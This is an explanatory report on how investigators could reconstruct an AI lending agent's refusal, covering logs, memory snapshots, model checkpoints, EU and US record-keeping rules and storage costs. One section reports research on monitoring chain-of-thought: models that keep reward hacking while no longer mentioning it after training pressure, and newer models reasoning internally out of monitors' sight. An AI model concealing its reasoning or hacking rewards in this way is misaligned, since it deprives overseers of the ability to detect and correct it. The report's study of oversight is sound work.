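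Even these results wouldn't settle what would have happened to this applicant. Of the 83 refusals with the line present, at least 37 would have become approvals without it, and at most 54 could have, because only 54 runs without the line ended in approval. So the chance that this refusal depended on the line is between 45% (37 ÷ 83) and 65% (54 ÷ 83). US civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, and this range extends both below and above 50%. The test gives much stronger evidence about how the lender treats this employer's staff in general.

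The investigator also has to trust the log, which the lender controls. One remedy is to store a hash of the previous entry in each new entry. Anyone who alters an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy in the next entry. Correcting that copy changes the next entry's hash too, so every later entry must also be changed. If the lender sends the latest hash to an outsider each day, it can't secretly rewrite earlier entries. Wang and colleagues found that few of the systems they surveyed report any such protection.

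An append-only memory can conflict with a duty to erase personal data. The lender could encrypt each entry with its own key and destroy the key when it has to erase that entry, which leaves a dated marker but no readable text. The links would also help with erasure, because a lender that can trace a summary back to a note can also find every summary that used the note. Ding and colleagues list five rules that an agent's memory should follow, including keeping track of sources and carrying deletions through to derived copies.

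### What the storage would cost

The lender could store all of this cheaply. Suppose it decides 1,000 applications a day and keeps everything for the 25 months (about 760 days) that Regulation B requires. Each decision uses 50,000 tokens of input, tool results and reasoning, or roughly 200 kilobytes of text. The memory holds 2,000 notes of 2 kilobytes each, and the lender retrains its 40-megabyte adapter every week. Assume storage costs 5 cents per gigabyte per month.

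| What the lender keeps | Calculation | Total size | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log of each decision | 760,000 × 200 KB | 152 GB | $7.60 |
| Complete copy of the memory each day | 760 × 4 MB | 3 GB | $0.15 |
| Every weekly adapter | 109 × 40 MB | 4.4 GB | $0.22 |
| Three versions of the underlying model | 3 × 140 GB | 420 GB | $21.00 |

The total is about $29 a month once the archive is full. If the assumed price or sizes were ten times too low, the lender would still pay about $290 a month. It would spend more on having staff search the archive and on protecting it, since a full log contains every applicant's finances.

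The underlying model is the largest item to store. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. If the model is closed, the provider would have to keep the old version running, which ties up expensive computers and could cost far more than storing a file.

Saving the model's internal calculations as well would be impractical. If the model has 80 layers and each produces 8,192 numbers per token, at 2 bytes per number, that comes to 1.3 megabytes per token, or about 65 gigabytes for one decision and 65 terabytes a day. The lender doesn't need to keep these numbers, because anyone with the saved input and weights can recompute them, apart from tiny differences between computers.

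### Reasons that never reach the log

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This seems the natural place to find out why the agent refused the loan. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended reading it to catch models that intend to misbehave, but warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the method might not last.

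OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests in 24 settings. In some tests, the researchers changed something in a model's surroundings, such as by adding a hint, and tested whether a second model, the monitor, could work out why the answer had changed. In almost every setting, the monitor did much better when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. This is the best measured evidence that a log of prompts and outputs leaves out a lot. But the reasoning was far from complete, and it revealed very little in one test of whether a model was flattering the user.

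Asking the model about its decision afterwards also helped. The researchers left the original prompt, reasoning and answer in the context window and asked questions such as whether the model had used the hint in a meaningful way. Monitors learned more from the model's new reasoning about these questions than from its replies. An investigator can repeat this months later only if the lender saved the original reasoning and the provider shows the new reasoning. Some providers don't show customers the full text of the reasoning.

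Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which developers accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without properly doing the task. The model's open discussion of reward hacking fell by 61%, but the share of reward hacks that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

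Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes at length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives the details. The model came from a small training run that was not part of any product, so these aren't figures for Gemini 4 Argon itself. The 61% refers to how often words related to hacking appeared. Over the same period, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. In a similar run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often as before, so it is fairly likely that the penalty caused the model to mention them less.

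If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. On these rough figures, the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts but used far fewer telltale words, so someone who searched its reasoning for those words would have thought the problem was disappearing.

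The lender could make the same mistake if its compliance staff noticed the agent writing about applicants' employers and penalised this in the next round of training. The agent might then stop mentioning employers in its reasoning even though they still affected its decisions, and the lender would have destroyed its best warning. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

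Newer models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's written reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that outside safety researchers had the same impression. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* attributes the change to a technique that also improved the model's performance. The model reportedly passes text through the same layers several times before writing the next word, which lets it do more of its reasoning internally.

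The trend doesn't depend on one technique. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that predicted text better before any further training also solved problems better without written reasoning, and some later training improved models' control over their reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover gathered evidence from other sources on problem-solving without written reasoning, reached a similar conclusion and called on all the leading developers to publish these figures.

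Customers may not find out in time how well a model can control its reasoning. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any current model, which nobody knew when it came out because the test for it didn't exist yet.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, try to reverse the trend with extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The training helped all three models they tested whose reasoning had become less revealing, including one where training against a monitor had caused the problem. In models without this problem, it also made unsafe answers easier to predict from the reasoning.

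This would not necessarily help the loan applicant. Reasoning that mentioned only the short credit history would predict the refusal perfectly and still omit the employer. The lender might do better with a smaller model that reasons for longer. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, such a model could match a larger one that reasoned little. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computing power.

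According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, experts are divided on whether models that reason entirely in their internal state will replace those that reason in text. If they do, a complete log of a decision could contain no reasoning. The investigator could still run the application with and without the disputed line, because that test depends only on the model's inputs and outputs.

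### From an answer back to the training data

If the line in memory explains only part of the refusal, the investigator may want to know which transcripts taught the June model to mark down the employer's staff. This differs from recovering a remark from the weights because the investigator may already have the transcripts.

The easiest method is to search the transcripts for passages that match the model's output. This works well if the model repeats the manager's words, but it doesn't work if the model has only learned a tendency to refuse. Other methods estimate how much each training example changed the probability of an answer. These methods use approximations that may fail for large models, so an expert should use them mainly to decide which transcripts to examine.

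Retraining is slower but easier to defend in court. An expert could train ten adapters on all the transcripts and ten on the same transcripts with every mention of the employer removed, then give all twenty the 10 June application without entry 240. If those mentions made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 185,000 chance that every adapter in the first group would refuse the application more often than any in the second. The expert could then restore only the manager's session of 3 March and repeat the test, although one remark among thousands of pages may have too small an effect to measure.

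This test requires the original transcripts, the underlying model and the training settings. A lender that saved only the finished adapter could show what its model did, but not what in its training caused that behavior.

### Has anyone tested a full reconstruction?

Researchers have tested parts of this process, such as whether a cited source supports a claim or which step caused an agent to fail. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that evaluates the complete chain from an agent's sources to its final action. They found these 26 by following citations from 15 starting works, so they could have missed one that does.

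Ding and colleagues have proposed a test that comes closer. It gives an agent a series of events, takes a snapshot of what the agent has stored, and scores whether the agent changed and recovered its records properly, regardless of how good its answers are. Their pilot illustrates which necessary details current memory software doesn't expose. The test is an early design and doesn't measure how often an investigator would succeed in reconstructing what an agent knew.

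The lender could measure this each quarter by picking 50 past decisions at random and asking someone who had not worked on them to identify the model version, list what the agent had read, trace every note to its source and run the decision again. If that person could do all of this for 48 of the 50, the lender would have good reason to trust its records. If they could do it for only 20, the lender would learn that its records were inadequate before a court or an examiner did.

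## What must companies record about AI agents, and should they record more?

No US federal law generally requires a company to keep the records needed to reconstruct an AI agent's decision. The European Union's 2024 AI Act goes further and places many of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. An agent that assessed consumers' loan applications in Europe would therefore be high-risk, but one that negotiated with a company's suppliers generally would not be, even if it spent large sums.

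### Europe's logging rules

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people notice when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and events that help its provider and deployer monitor it. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. A lender that builds its own agent on a commercial model could well be both.

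Providers must keep these logs for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. The duty covers only logs under their control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Regulated financial institutions must keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires, which may mean keeping them longer. datenschutz-notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* calls the six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. This helps companies because data protection law otherwise makes them justify keeping personal data at all.

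None of this applies yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Legislators said that technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were running late.

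Systems already in use before the new date are exempt until their designs change significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs haven't changed. A private lender that starts using its agent in November 2027 would therefore have no duty under Article 12 at first. It is unclear whether fine-tuning the model every week would end the exemption, because fine-tuning replaces the weights but does not change the program or its purpose. If the exemption continues, the agent could keep learning from new transcripts for years without the lender having to log anything.

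Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets detailed minimum requirements for logs only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it checked, what input produced a match and who verified the result. *Record-keeping*, from aai-institute, points out that the Act doesn't specify what data to record for other systems.

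Suppose a European lender's agent recommends refusing an applicant on 10 June 2028, when the rules are in force. The log records the time, the application number, the model version, the numbers of the five memory entries the agent read, its recommendation and the name of the officer who approved it. That would arguably satisfy Article 12. But if the agent has since rewritten those entries, nobody can use their numbers to find out what it read. The model version identifies a set of weights but doesn't show what the model learned from the lender's transcripts. Unless financial services law required the lender to keep the log longer, it could delete it on 10 December.

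A regulator could argue that the system should also log the merging of two notes if it changes who gets a loan, because the merge is then relevant to spotting a risk. That is a fair reading of Article 12's purposes, but the lender could comply by recording only that a merge took place, without saving the text before and after. Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years, including a description of the training data, but a description of several thousand transcripts would be unlikely to include one manager's remark.

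### What US prosecutors will ask

On 3 December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche sent federal prosecutors a memorandum on how to judge companies' controls over AI. The Department of Justice (2026) announced it as guidance on compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence". President Trump had ordered federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", and Goudsward (2026) reports that the department's staff are to use it even in court filings when appropriate. Despite the name, the memorandum covers more than the most advanced models. Robinson notes that a footnote refers to the existing statutory definition of AI, which is broad enough to include many ordinary business tools.

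The Justice Department prepared the guidance with a new task force that coordinates its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

Blanche told prosecutors to check whether a company's files give a "reliable account" of what an AI system did and of the part people played, including any instructions they gave it, what they decided and whether anyone raised a warning. The sample questions include whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across the company's own systems and those of third parties, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. Prosecutors are also to ask whether choosing zero data retention was reasonable given the risks of the use, and whether the company kept other evidence.

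The memorandum creates no new legal duty. It does not require any particular "technology, testing method, recordkeeping procedure or compliance structure" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). The department also says it does not want to be a "general regulator" of AI.

Most of the other principles restate ordinary criminal law. Using AI doesn't change the elements of an offence, and handing a task to a system doesn't protect the company or its staff. A system's unexpected behaviour doesn't by itself make a company criminally liable. Weak controls don't usually prove criminal intent, with limited exceptions such as the Bank Secrecy Act, a law against money laundering. Prosecutors will look at what the company allowed the system to do, who was responsible for overseeing it and whether the controls suited the risks. Instructing an agent to "follow the law" isn't enough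 on its own. A company can get credit for a compliance programme that failed to prevent misconduct, especially if it caught the problem in time to fix and report it.

Guidance like this matters even if it creates no new duty, because prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to bring charges. The department may also have given more weight to some voluntary promises. The memorandum describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as informative. The accord calls for rigorous internal controls, and Robinson advises companies to watch how it figures in compliance reviews.

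Robinson gives the example of an agent that reprices a supplier contract, emails the other side and books the order overnight. A similar agent might set a company's own prices and end up matching a competitor's price every night. Price-fixing is a crime if the companies agreed to it, so prosecutors need to know whether a person told the agent to match the price or it did so on its own. If the agent's memory contains a sales director's instruction, that is a record of a human instruction, which the memorandum expressly covers. A tendency the model picked up in training is neither an instruction nor an action, so a "reliable account" might leave it out.

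The guidance gives a company more reason to keep a complete log if it did nothing wrong, since the log would show that nobody gave the instruction. If its sales director did give the instruction, the company might prefer to have no log and lose credit for its compliance programme, because prosecutors may then be unable to prove an agreement. Court sanctions for destroying evidence don't remove this incentive, since they generally don't punish a company for never having made the record.

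### How much zero data retention matters

A customer with zero data retention can still keep its own copy of prompts and outputs. Zero data retention would also make no difference to an investigator who reached the invented US lender on 1 September, because the provider normally deletes its logs after 30 days and would already have deleted the one for the 10 June decision.

The choice matters more in the first 30 days. When the applicant's lawyer wrote on 20 June, the lender could have asked its provider to save the log, but under zero data retention the provider would have had nothing to save. A provider's copy is also useful because the lender can't alter it, although the lender could get some of the same assurance by regularly sending hashes of its own log to an outside party.

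Whether the choice was reasonable therefore depends mostly on what else the company kept. A lender should have little trouble with a prosecutor if it chose zero data retention because loan applications contain bank statements, and wrote a full log of each decision to its own encrypted archive. If it kept no log, it would have to explain why nobody needed to be able to check how it made loan decisions. A marketing team that uses a model to draft slogans may reasonably keep nothing.

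Robinson's list of things to watch includes how companies' retention choices are treated when they are made to comply with privacy laws. A company can partly protect itself by recording, when it makes such a choice, the law or risk that prompted it and what the company will keep instead.

### Is existing law enough?

The Justice Department's view is that existing law already covers AI. The memorandum, as Smalley quotes it, places AI under "long-standing, pre-existing legal obligations", like any other product. FINRA told brokerages much the same about its own rules. This approach has worked fairly well for evidence that exists. Rule 34 covered computer data long before AI agents existed, and it covers an agent's notes without amendment. The approach works less well for evidence that nobody had to create, such as a record of the sales director's instruction or the name of the manager behind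 a merged note.

Others think the law is adequate but companies' logs are not. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are "conformance-insufficient" for high-risk work that people and AI do together. It attributes many serious failures to confusion about who was in charge or whether anyone was really checking. It proposes logging each transfer of authority between person and system, each time a person exercised oversight, how they dealt with mistakes, and who was responsible for the final decision.

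IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* similarly criticises companies for producing an organisation chart to prove human oversight, when useful evidence would name the reviewer and record the reviewer's authority, what triggers an intervention and what happened when the system misbehaved.

These additions would help the rejected applicant somewhat, by showing whether the loan officer did more than click "approve" and perhaps how long the officer spent on the decision. They wouldn't show where the line about the employer came from unless the log also linked each memory entry to its source. The paper illustrates its schema with an invented hiring process and the Air Canada chatbot case, so the schema hasn't yet been shown to help in a real investigation. aai-institute comes closer to what the applicant needs on training. It suggests giving every dataset and training run an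 identifier so that someone can later work out how a model was made, though this helps only if the company also keeps the dataset.

Another position is that the law should require organisations to record their reasons for decisions that seriously affect people. Ramzanali and Mullins come closest to this when they criticise federal agencies, which are accountable to the public in a way that private companies usually aren't. But being refused a loan or a job can do as much harm as many official decisions, and the person refused can't use freedom-of-information law against a company.

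Some laws already require companies to explain their decisions. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons, either automatically or on request. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions and of the main elements of those decisions. However, most US employers have no general duty to tell job applicants why they were rejected.

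### Objections to keeping more

OpenAI objected on privacy grounds when a court ordered it to save conversations that its users had deleted. SIFMA, the brokerages' trade association, has objected to the cost. A full log also attracts thieves, because it puts every applicant's finances in one archive.

A more technical worry concerns rules that treat a model as if it contained records. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) gives an example from intelligence law. Without the guidance that the US government issued in 2024, an intelligence agency that acquired a commercial model could arguably have "collected" all the personal data in the model's training set, which would have triggered retention and oversight duties not designed for AI models. A similar rule for companies could be absurd, because a shop that downloaded a free model to answer customers' questions might become responsible for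 millions of strangers' records, none of which it could find.

The objection that keeping records discourages candour predates AI. Chief Justice Burger wrote in *United States v. Nixon* (1974) that people who expect their remarks to become public "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". He was writing about a president's advisers, and the Supreme Court still ordered President Nixon to hand over the tapes. A manager who knows that an AI agent's notes will be kept may well stop telling it that a certain workforce is a poor risk. That would not harm loan applicants unless the manager told the loan officers in an unrecorded conversation instead.

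Investigators may also be unable to process the records companies keep. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-DOJ Official Says Trump Team Ditched Digital Litigation Focus* (2025) reports a farewell message from John Haried, the Justice Department's former electronic litigation director. Haried said that in May 2025 the department's leaders disbanded the groups working to improve how its lawyers process rapidly growing volumes of digital data, and did not replace them. A year after that message, the department is asking companies whether their AI records are complete. Haried's complaint was about prosecutors' capacity to handle evidence, and he did not argue that companies should keep fewer records.

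The applicant needs one of the lender's logs in full and a search of the others for the employer's name, which a computer can do quickly. If each decision involves 50,000 tokens, or about 37,500 words, a person reading 250 words a minute needs two and a half hours for one log. Reading all 760,000 logs from a 25-month period would take 1.9 million hours, so volume is a serious problem when nobody has indexed the material, or when a request covers everything because the company can't say which records relate to which decision.

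### Memory snapshots and saved models

A law could require companies to save copies of an agent's memory at fixed intervals. This would cost the lender cents a month. A company with 10 million users, each with 100 kilobytes of notes, would add 1 terabyte a day if it made daily copies. Keeping 180 days of copies at 5 cents per gigabyte per month would cost about $9,000 a month, or less than a tenth of a cent per user.

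The harm to privacy is much greater. If a user deleted a note about an illness on 1 March, it would remain in the snapshots until late August. A rule limited to agents that make important decisions about other people would avoid most of that harm, because it would not cover personal assistants.

Companies could also easily avoid the rule. A lender could move the line about the employer from the agent's memory into its standing instructions or a retrieval store, or train the model on it and delete the text. Requiring the lender to log everything the agent read before each decision would capture the instructions and the retrieved passages. Snapshots would still be useful because they show what the agent could have read but didn't, such as a newer note about good repayments.

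Information in the weights needs a different rule, under which a company keeps each version of a model (often called a checkpoint) that it used for decisions. Saving a small adapter every week costs very little. If the lender instead retrained a whole 70-billion-parameter model every week, after 25 months it would have 109 versions of 140 gigabytes each. Storing these versions, about 15 terabytes in total, would cost roughly $760 a month. A lender of this size can afford that, but it could be a burden for a small firm.

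The lender can't save a closed model that it only rents. A rule for lenders alone would therefore push companies towards rented models, while applying the rule to the provider could oblige it to keep old models in working order for every customer who had used them. A compromise would require providers to announce changes in advance and keep a replaced version available for a fixed period, so that customers could finish any tests.

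Keeping a model's weights can also conflict with other legal duties. The EU's data protection regulators think weights can contain personal data, and the FTC has ordered a company to delete models it built from improperly used photographs. A retention rule would need an exception for orders like that, preferably one that let a court have the model tested before the company deleted it.

A rule that covered only an AI agent's memory, or only its weights, would encourage companies to put what they know in the other. Lawmakers would need to cover both, and would have to include the training transcripts if they wanted anyone to find out why a model had changed.

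### Reasons and presumptions

Reasons written by people cost more than storage. At three minutes each, writing reasons for the lender's 1,000 daily decisions would take 50 hours of staff time, or $2,000 a day at $40 an hour. Companies would naturally have the AI system write them instead, at almost no cost, but its explanation may not match what produced the decision.

The lender could truthfully cite the applicant's short credit history and leave out the employer. A regulator could make a duty to give reasons harder to evade by rerunning a random sample of refusals with individual inputs removed. If removing the line about the employer often turned refusals into approvals, the lender's notices had probably left out a main reason. These reruns require the same saved inputs and weights as any other reconstruction, so a duty to give reasons does little by itself to expose a hidden rule.

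Companies may also try to avoid any rule about "AI decisions" by having an employee sign each one. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover decisions in which an AI recommendation played a material part. The logs of human oversight described above would help show whether the employee ever disagreed with the AI's recommendations.

The harshest proposal is to presume against a company that can't explain a decision. Europe has a precedent in *Danfoss* (1989), in which a Danish union challenged a pay system so opaque that women couldn't tell why they earned less on average than men. The EU's Court of Justice held that once a worker showed such a difference across a relatively large number of employees, the company had to prove that its pay practice wasn't discriminatory. Under the same rule, applicants to the lender would first have to show an unusual rate of refusals among the employer's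 staff, so the lender wouldn't have to defend every refusal in court.

US federal judges can't presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable without proof of intent, so a general presumption of this kind would need a change in the law. It would cost careful companies fairly little. Suppose the lender refuses 300 applications a day, or 109,500 a year, and one refused applicant in a thousand brings a claim that meets the *Danfoss* condition, making about 110 claims a year. The lender would face the presumption in about 4 of them if it could reconstruct 96% of its decisions, compared with about 66 if it could reconstruct only 40%. The presumption would put more of the cost on companies with poor records than any other proposal, and would let each company decide how to keep its records.

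If the presumption only loosely defines what counts as explaining a decision, a company could defeat it without keeping any records, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for any refusal in seconds. A safer test would be whether the company kept what an independent expert needs to rerun the decision. A small lender that rents its model might fail that test because its provider had withdrawn the old version, so the presumption should not apply to a company that took reasonable steps to save what it could.
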